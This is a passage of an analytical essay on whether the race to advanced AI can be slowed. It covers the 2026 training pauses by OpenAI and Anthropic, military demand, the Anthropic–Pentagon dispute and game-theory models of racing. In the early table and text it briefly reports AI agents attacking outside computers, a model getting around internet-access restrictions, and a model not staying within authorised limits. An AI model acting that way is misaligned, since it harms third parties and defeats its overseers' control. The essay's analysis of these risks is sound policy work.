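Both companies nevertheless slowed down in 2026, although no law required it. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) give the details of the August pause. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the length of the September pause. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic described its summer pause in a post of 31 August, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* carried the Associated Press report on Anthropic's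 November delay.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Trigger | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Its agents' attack on outside computers in July, and early evidence that Astra might be a critical hacking risk | The large run on 28 August, but not some smaller experiments |
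| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks, and outside tests of hacking ability | Came after its models had got into outside systems during tests | The training environments, after the several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got around restrictions on internet access | Training and evaluation, after 11 days |
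| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Nothing by 18 November, when OpenAI gave it as an example of a model it was holding back |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Due in January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its safety progress |

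OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra on 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed work on a model because of hacking concerns. OpenAI's framework required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards. This written promise therefore seems to have had some effect, although the same framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in other circumstances.

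OpenAI's pauses, and apparently Anthropic's summer one, followed problems with their own systems. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, official inquiries and worried customers, so much of the harm falls on the company itself. Stopping for that reason is easier than stopping to protect strangers from a danger that may never arise. The pauses are therefore only limited evidence about the externality in the inevitability argument, where most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

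Anthropic's November delay is a better test, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

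Employees can also put pressure on a company to slow down. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had left by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have followed without a pause. De Garis, by contrast, expected worried researchers to resign and leave the rest to carry on faster. If Freedman is right, the prospect of resignations helped slow the company down, at least while skilled researchers were hard to replace.

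Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. On his figures, Anthropic is giving up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China. But METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace. Anthropic is delaying only one stage of one model, so the delay offsets only a small part of the recent acceleration.

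### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The harm is hard to see from outside. Astra still began to reach customers on 3 September and tied for first place within days. Anthropic took the lead later that month, but it released Claude Opus 5.5 only two days after OpenAI's second pause began, so that pause can't be the reason. The August pause might have delayed a stronger response from OpenAI, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra certainly eliminated one that would have come in October. Even so, unnamed sources said OpenAI's revenue was rising quickly at the end of September.

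Investors did not punish Anthropic either, despite the common assumption that they punish any delay. The company joined the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and announced its delay 11 days later. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was then facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. A single day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought that six weeks would make no difference. A delay of a year, with rivals pulling ahead, would be a much harder test.

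OpenAI's rivals did not at first follow its August pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios wrote that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping". Anthropic disclosed a narrower pause of its own at the end of the month. When it delayed its next model in November, it asked other companies to do the same.

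OpenAI replied within hours but did not offer a matching delay. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, instead proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing a threshold. Shared standards would let companies keep developing AI without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage. OpenAI also said that it makes its safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. If that is sincere, the laboratories are closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, and each might take more precautions if it could see what the others were doing. So far, though, the companies have mostly paused for their own reasons and for a few weeks at a time.

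### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a common standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them. In December the companies set target dates for hiring the auditors and convening the committees.

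The Accord could make the companies trust each other a little more if the auditors' findings become known. But it is voluntary and not legally binding, and it does not limit how fast anyone may build. Banks rely on a borrower's audited accounts partly because the borrower can go to prison for falsifying them, whereas a court could not punish a company under the Accord for misleading its AI auditor. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust is not enough, the Accord will have almost no effect.

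### Other profitable technologies

Six months of pauses can't show whether an industry would permanently give up a large profit, but older technologies provide a longer record. The research group AI Impacts has collected cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* excludes dangers that would fall directly on the decision-maker, so the cases test whether people can forgo profit to avoid harming others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* provides the estimates of value, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* provides most of the explanations.

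Geoengineering offers the largest continuing gains. The version discussed here would spray tiny particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and would cost about a thousandth of that. Nobody has deployed it, and scientists and environmental groups have stopped even small experiments. Opponents of the experiments say nobody has shown the technology to be safe, though showing that would require experiments.

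Nuclear power spread, but not everywhere. Protests stopped a Californian plant at Bodega Bay in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, to close its plants. AI Impacts' table estimates that countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, while its essay gives a figure of tens of billions of dollars in some cases. American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build, so companies built fewer and had fewer chances to learn how to build them more cheaply.

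The third case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner. AI Impacts estimates that this would have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and saved 100,000 to a million lives. But researchers ran no challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. The ethics boards that oversee medical research had a strong reason for caution, because people blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths that a faster trial would have prevented.

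These sums are large even compared with the trillions the world now spends on AI each year, but they are mostly gains to society, not to whoever would have built the technology. Somebody who cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. Pfizer would have saved many lives with an earlier vaccine but might not have sold many more doses. An AI company, by contrast, charges its customers directly. AI Impacts considers this gap between social and private gains the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation, and says the real temptation could have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion.

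Restraint over nuclear power was also local. Italy could abandon it while France kept building plants, and Italians worried about an accident at home still got most of what they wanted. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, stopping AI development only in Italy would do little to protect Italians. AI Impacts points out that even regulation as strict and successful as that of nuclear power would not be enough in that case.

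But some of what restrained these technologies could work on AI. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would probably be ruined even if the trial succeeded, because doctors and customers would avoid it. An AI company could face the same reaction for training a dangerous model in violation of safety rules, but only once such rules exist and most people respect them. Disasters can also change opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, whereas the AI incidents of July 2026, which hurt nobody, led to pauses of a few weeks.

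Human germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit, is closer to AI in that clinics could charge for it. AI Impacts lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case that it has not investigated. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Many countries forbid the practice, and no industry has grown up around it, though the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a startup called Preventive had raised $30 million to study it. Yet, as with cloning, any advantage would take decades to arrive, so rival countries have little reason to hurry, whereas a better AI model can win customers within weeks.

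Mirror bacteria are closer to AI in the danger they pose. They would be living cells made of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists warned that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread unchecked. They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Some of the group had been working towards mirror cells. Scientists have since held meetings, the first in Paris in 2025, to discuss which research to rule out.

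A laboratory's mistake with mirror bacteria, as with advanced AI, could harm everyone, including the people responsible. But the scientists acted when mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away and no company depended on them for revenue. They also had less to give up, because chemists can already make mirror-image molecules for medicines without a living mirror cell. AI companies, by contrast, already have hundreds of billions of dollars invested and customers waiting for the next model.

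## How strong the military pressure is

An army doesn't need its projects to make a profit, so armed forces could keep advanced AI development going even if investors lost interest. In his 2001 manuscript, de Garis expected defence ministries to push the development of artificial brains, with the results reaching the commercial sector only later. He thought this had been the pattern for over a century. But if armed forces mainly buy what companies have already built, military demand only adds to the commercial pressure.

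### Fear of Japan

Governments have raced to build advanced AI before. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could understand speech, translate between languages and reason from large stores of facts. The project was civilian and Japan was an American ally, but it alarmed many Americans. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the United States could lose its lead in computing.

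That year the Pentagon's DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and the navy a system to help manage battles. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, puts the cost at about $1 billion over ten years. By their account, DARPA's researchers wanted such a programme anyway, and fear of Japan helped them get the money from Congress.

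Both projects fell short. Japan had spent more than $400 million by 1992, Andrew Pollack reported that year in the New York Times. Its engineers built machines that could draw many logical conclusions at once, but Japanese computer companies did not want the technology, and the government offered to give the software away. The American vehicle could slowly follow a paved road but had trouble with shadows. By the end of the 1980s, DARPA had moved much of the money from machine intelligence to faster computers in general.

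Fear of a rival brought in a lot of money for a goal that nobody knew how to reach, though the rival's project did not justify that fear. This partly supports the view that building advanced AI is inevitable, because a government may start racing in response to little more than another country's announcement. But DARPA cut its spending when the results disappointed, so the pressure did not sustain itself.

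### Alarm in Washington and Beijing

De Garis predicted in 2001 that within 20 years planners in Washington and Beijing would be alarmed by each other's intelligent weapons, and he was largely right. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon and warned that Chinese forces risked technological surprise and a widening gap with their rivals. In March 2021 an American commission led by Eric Schmidt reported that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Planners who want bigger budgets have reason to sound alarmed, but both governments went on to buy AI.

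He was less accurate about what would alarm them. He had in mind robot soldiers and computers that plan wars, but by 2021 the two armed forces were mostly buying drones and software for tasks like sorting images and predicting when equipment would fail.

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI purchases comes from contracts. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, identified 343 contracts for AI equipment in the Chinese armed forces' published purchase records for part of 2020. It estimated that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as America's. Secret contracts could make the true figure much higher. Many of the suppliers were private technology companies. In October 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned models from DeepSeek, a private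 Chinese AI company. So Chinese forces also seem to be adopting commercial AI, although they may be developing other systems in secret.

### Who pays

The American sums have since grown much larger. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion, including $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the logistics to support them, according to DefenseScoop (2026). *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* reports that this money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had about $226 million in 2026. The new budget would be about 237 times as large. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports a further $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control, including $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal".

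These are requests, and much of the money depends on a special budget bill. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) called this a bet. The Department of War's (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* includes $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in that bill. This figure probably overlaps with the others, so adding them together would double-count some of the money.

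If Congress granted both the $53.6 billion and the $58.5 billion, and the two did not overlap, the total would be about $112 billion. That is less than a sixth of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. At their planned rate, the four companies would spend as much as Strategic Computing cost in total in about 12 hours, or a day and a half after adjusting for inflation. Much of the military money would also go to aircraft, training and supply lines, which do little to make AI more capable.

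The Pentagon is also a small customer for the companies building the most capable models. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. By the following July, Anthropic's annualised revenue was reportedly above $65 billion, so even the full amount would have been about 0.3% of a year's revenue.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued a memorandum under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War (2026)). Its seven main projects include GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial models, and Swarm Forge, which concerns groups of drones. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for programme managers, highlights a requirement for "AI Model Parity", which means that the armed forces should have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. In setting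 this target, the department is expecting companies to lead and is trying not to fall far behind. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, has said that the department used too little AI in the past.

De Garis was therefore wrong about the direction of the spillover, at least for now. American taxpayers financed much of the early research, but commercial investment pays for most of today's progress, and the armed forces adapt the results. If investors withdrew, a government that thought its security depended on AI might take over the funding. To replace the companies' spending, it would need several times the amount the Pentagon has requested.

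### Better weapons and general AI

A fierce race in autonomous weapons does not imply a race to build machines that match people at most intellectual work. A drone that recognises tanks needs to be cheap, fast and able to work when the enemy jams its radio, but it does not need skills unrelated to its task. An army could buy a million such drones without bringing advanced AI any closer.

But the distinction is less clear for military desk jobs. An intelligence analyst reads foreign newspapers, studies photographs, asks why a railway line is suddenly busy and writes a report. A planner needs to know about fuel, weather and politics. A more general model would probably be better at these jobs, and at hacking. The armed forces may also badly want a general model that they didn't order. Anthropic built Mythos as a commercial product, but Michael described it in May 2026 as "a separate national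 security moment" because of its ability to find and fix software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, offers a little evidence of how soldiers think about much more advanced AI. Chalmers discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the military or another part of the government might try to prevent AI that could improve itself far beyond human intelligence. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. This is the argument for racing, made by people with no product to sell. But it was one informal conversation, and it concerned whether the government would prevent such AI, not whether the military would fund it.

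US Army major Kyle Hopkins (2022) argues in *Singularity Race*, his master's thesis at the army's staff college, that the first country to control a superintelligence could gain an advantage comparable to those from earlier military revolutions, such as the invention of nuclear weapons. He found that superintelligence posed an extreme risk to future American operations in the medium term, and possibly sooner. His views are not necessarily those of the college or any other government agency. He describes the thesis in his acknowledgments as exploring "topics on the edges of current knowledge", so superintelligence was hardly a routine part of military planning in 2022.

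### What China's leaders want

The White House says that America is in an AI race, and the case for racing depends on what China is trying to do. China's leaders are promoting AI, but there is a dispute over whether they want to reach AGI first or to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. If they want to spread useful AI, America can compete with them commercially without having to beat them to AGI, which people may be unable to control.

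Most of the public evidence points to the second aim. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications. In August the government published a plan called AI Plus, which sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no target date for AGI. In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. A government that expected AGI to be decisive within a few years would be unlikely to turn away chips, although this one was a weakened model made for the Chinese market, so China gave up less by refusing it.

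Several facts support the other reading. The state backs an institute in Beijing devoted to general AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's goal, and Alibaba has its roadmap to superintelligence. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine needed to make the most advanced chips, in a government effort that people involved compared to the Manhattan Project. But China would want its own chips for almost any purpose, including weapons and ordinary phones, so the effort is only weak evidence that it is pursuing AGI in particular.

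The companies also lack the computing power to meet their ambitions. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's work on Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the best American ones within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said serving customers used most of the available computing power. If China's leaders were determined to reach AGI first, they would probably direct scarce chips to the companies most likely to build it.

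Most likely, some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI while their government mainly wants AI that will be useful soon. This is consistent with what Rendall and colleagues found. A secret project remains possible, and policy could change. The data centres, power stations and engineers used to spread AI through the economy would also help China if it later rushed to build AGI.

This potential is a good reason for America to watch China closely and protect its own laboratories from theft, but a much weaker reason to race now, particularly if racing would prompt China to start racing too.

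### A supplier that refused

If armed forces depend on companies for their best AI, a company might be able to refuse them. Anthropic did so in 2026 over two uses of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing laws were not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth wanted every AI contract to permit "any lawful use".

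The two met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other suppliers, and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use, while invoking the Act implies that the military can't do without it.

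After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon began removing Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. Freedom Bunker notes that the government normally reserves the supply chain label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures in March. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such sweeping penalties.

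The appeals court in Washington upheld the other label two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic said it had no hidden way to switch Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Michael repeated that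 Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk.

A supplier can refuse the military and survive if it has enough other customers. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it still raised a record sum on the stock market in November. A small company that sold mostly to the military could hardly have done the same.

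Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of AI, but replacing Claude took time. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials in September expected to move all classified work to other companies' models by October. That would be about seven months after Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. If several leading companies had refused together, he would have had far fewer to choose from.

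Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI's experience suggests that this threat has limits. In July it published principles under which its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These restrictions closely resemble Anthropic's in wording, but similar wording can permit different things depending on how the terms are legally defined.

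Hegseth's demand was about how the armed forces could use Claude. He did not ask Anthropic to make its models more capable or to build them faster, which the company kept doing for its other customers. The dispute is therefore strong evidence of military pressure on the terms of sale, but it shows very little about whether such pressure determines how fast AI is developed.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

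Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons, one of the uses that Anthropic refused. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons by the end of 2026.

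The convention's review conference instead ended on 21 November by deciding to spend two more years working out an "instrument", which may or may not be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will draft it and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

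Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that all the others support.

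The outcome is good evidence that some of the strongest military powers won't yet give up autonomous weapons, but it is only weak evidence of what other countries would do. The countries in favour of a ban may be giving up less, since many of them could not build the most advanced weapons anyway. They could write a treaty without the countries that object, but it would not bind the armed forces most likely to use such weapons.

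Even a strict treaty banning weapons that choose their own human targets would leave most of the AI race unrestricted. A company could still train a model that does the work of a lawyer, an engineer and an intelligence analyst, and an army could still subscribe to it.

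## Whether racing is rational for those who race

Companies and governments are under pressure to race, but racing is not always in their interest. That depends largely on how dangerous they believe the race is, and a difference of a few percentage points in their estimate of the risk can change the answer.

Take an invented example. Two states each choose whether to race to advanced AI or hold back. If both hold, each gets 3. If there is a race, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10, but a catastrophe would cost both of them 100. The chance of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win. A state that races alone therefore gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −100 with probability p, which averages 10 − 110p. The same reasoning gives the other payoffs:

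| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 3 | −10 − 90p |
| **Race** | 10 − 110p | −100q |

Three different beliefs about the danger produce three different games:

| Believed risk | Both hold | Racing alone | Holding alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, q = 5% | 3 | 7.8 | −11.8 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 8%, q = 12% | 3 | 1.2 | −17.2 | −12 | Assurance game |
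| p = 8%, q = 20% | 3 | 1.2 | −17.2 | −20 | Holding is always better |

At the lowest risks, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets −5 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. If the risk of disaster is 8% when one state races (p) and 12% when both do (q), each state does better by doing what its rival does. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of its rival racing was below about 26%. If q rises to 20%, a second racer adds so much danger that a state does better to hold back and let its rival win.

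The prize is the same in all three cases. If its rival holds, a state should hold too when p is above about 6.4%, because racing alone is then worth less than 3. If its rival races, the state should join in when q is less than 10% plus nine-tenths of p. Joining a race can therefore be rational even when starting it would not have been. For example, if p is 8% and the rival is already racing, the state faces that 8% risk anyway, and joining adds only four percentage points in exchange for an even chance of winning.

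Officials who believed the figures in the middle row and expected their rival to race would be rational to accept a 12% risk. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race could lead to this kind of double-digit gamble.

The two states may also disagree about the danger. A state that believes the first row races whatever its rival does. The rival then races too if it believes the second row, although it expects a payoff of −12, but holds back and probably loses if it believes the third. Convincing one government of the danger is therefore not enough. A scientific assessment that both governments trusted might do more to prevent a race than another warning to the one already worried.

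Racing might also be fairly safe with one racer but very dangerous with two. If p is 5% and q is 20%, each state wants to be the only racer but would rather give way than race against the other. Game theorists call this chicken. Each state then gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, so a state's claim that nothing can stop it may be a bargaining tactic.

These results also depend on how bad a catastrophe is compared with defeat. In the example it is ten times as bad. If it were a hundred times as bad, a state whose rival holds would do better to hold too at any risk above about 0.7%.

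### Skill, safety and enmity

In practice, developers also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model of that choice.

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random skill level between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

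For example, a team with a skill of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with a skill of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.7 and has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum skill, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 5, the best possible team can be so far ahead of a weak one that the weak team can't catch up even by dropping every precaution. If µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on how much risk each team takes.

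Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for three situations that differ in what the teams know.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. This can happen because a team may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More teams (n) and more enmity (e) make the race more dangerous,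 while a greater role for skill (µ) makes it safer.

If each team knows only its own skill, less skilled teams choose lower safety levels. A team with skill x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If all the teams know each other's skill, only the gap ∆ between the best two matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win by cutting its own to just below s − ∆. This is worth doing only if s is above ∆/e, where e is the teams' enmity, so the leader lowers its safety to ∆/e. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70% even though no team overtakes it.

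When µ is 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any skill levels | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

### Why knowing more can make things worse

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because each team then has to choose its precautions for an average contest, in which cutting corners rarely changes the result. A team that knows it is weak has more to gain from cutting corners, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut them to stay ahead.

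There are two exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, disaster is less likely if teams know each other's skill than if each knows only its own. With two teams, µ (how much skill matters) at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% in the first case and 56% in the second. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak.

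AI companies are probably closest to the situation in which everyone knows everything, since independent firms test and rank their AI systems. In the model, a tie at the top, like the one between Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026, means the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. But both companies paused some of their work that year for reasons the model leaves out, so its percentages are not forecasts.

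The result about information also depends on how much a small lead is worth. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that when states learn about each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they are far apart, or drastically cut safety to win if they are close. In their model, it is usually safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own, unless a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the extreme case, in which even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

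None of this is an argument against verification, which would tell a state whether its rival is holding back, not how skilled it is.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by merging teams, sharing discoveries, and favouring lines of research in which recklessness gains little. Reducing enmity may be the best approach, because it lowers the danger in all three situations. Tomasik (2013) considers the extreme case in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, arguing that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won.

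### Waiting for a safer version

The teams in that model choose once, but real developers can wait and learn more before they use a technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can do this as their knowledge grows through three levels. At each point, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. Once it reaches the second level, it can also choose to deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

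Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can increase the danger. In one of their examples, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low. If the most powerful available version of the technology has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it immediately. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can wait, and above 20% the leader can wait too. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues think this could happen with autonomous weapons if partial progress persuades governments that the weapons are safe enough to use.

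Safety research does reduce the danger once states are already willing to deploy the most powerful version. Very hostile rivals are willing to deploy it at higher levels of risk, so safety research is more likely to help between them.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind gives up if it has almost no chance of winning. If it is fairly close and very hostile to the leader, it may gamble on a crude version of the technology that it barely understands. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. If the trailing state caught up, it could get the same performance with less risk, so a close race would be safer. A close race is instead the most dangerous kind in the model where all competitors know each other's skill. The results differ mainly because Stafford and colleagues' model lets evenly matched states wait, in the hope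 of winning later with a safe technology.

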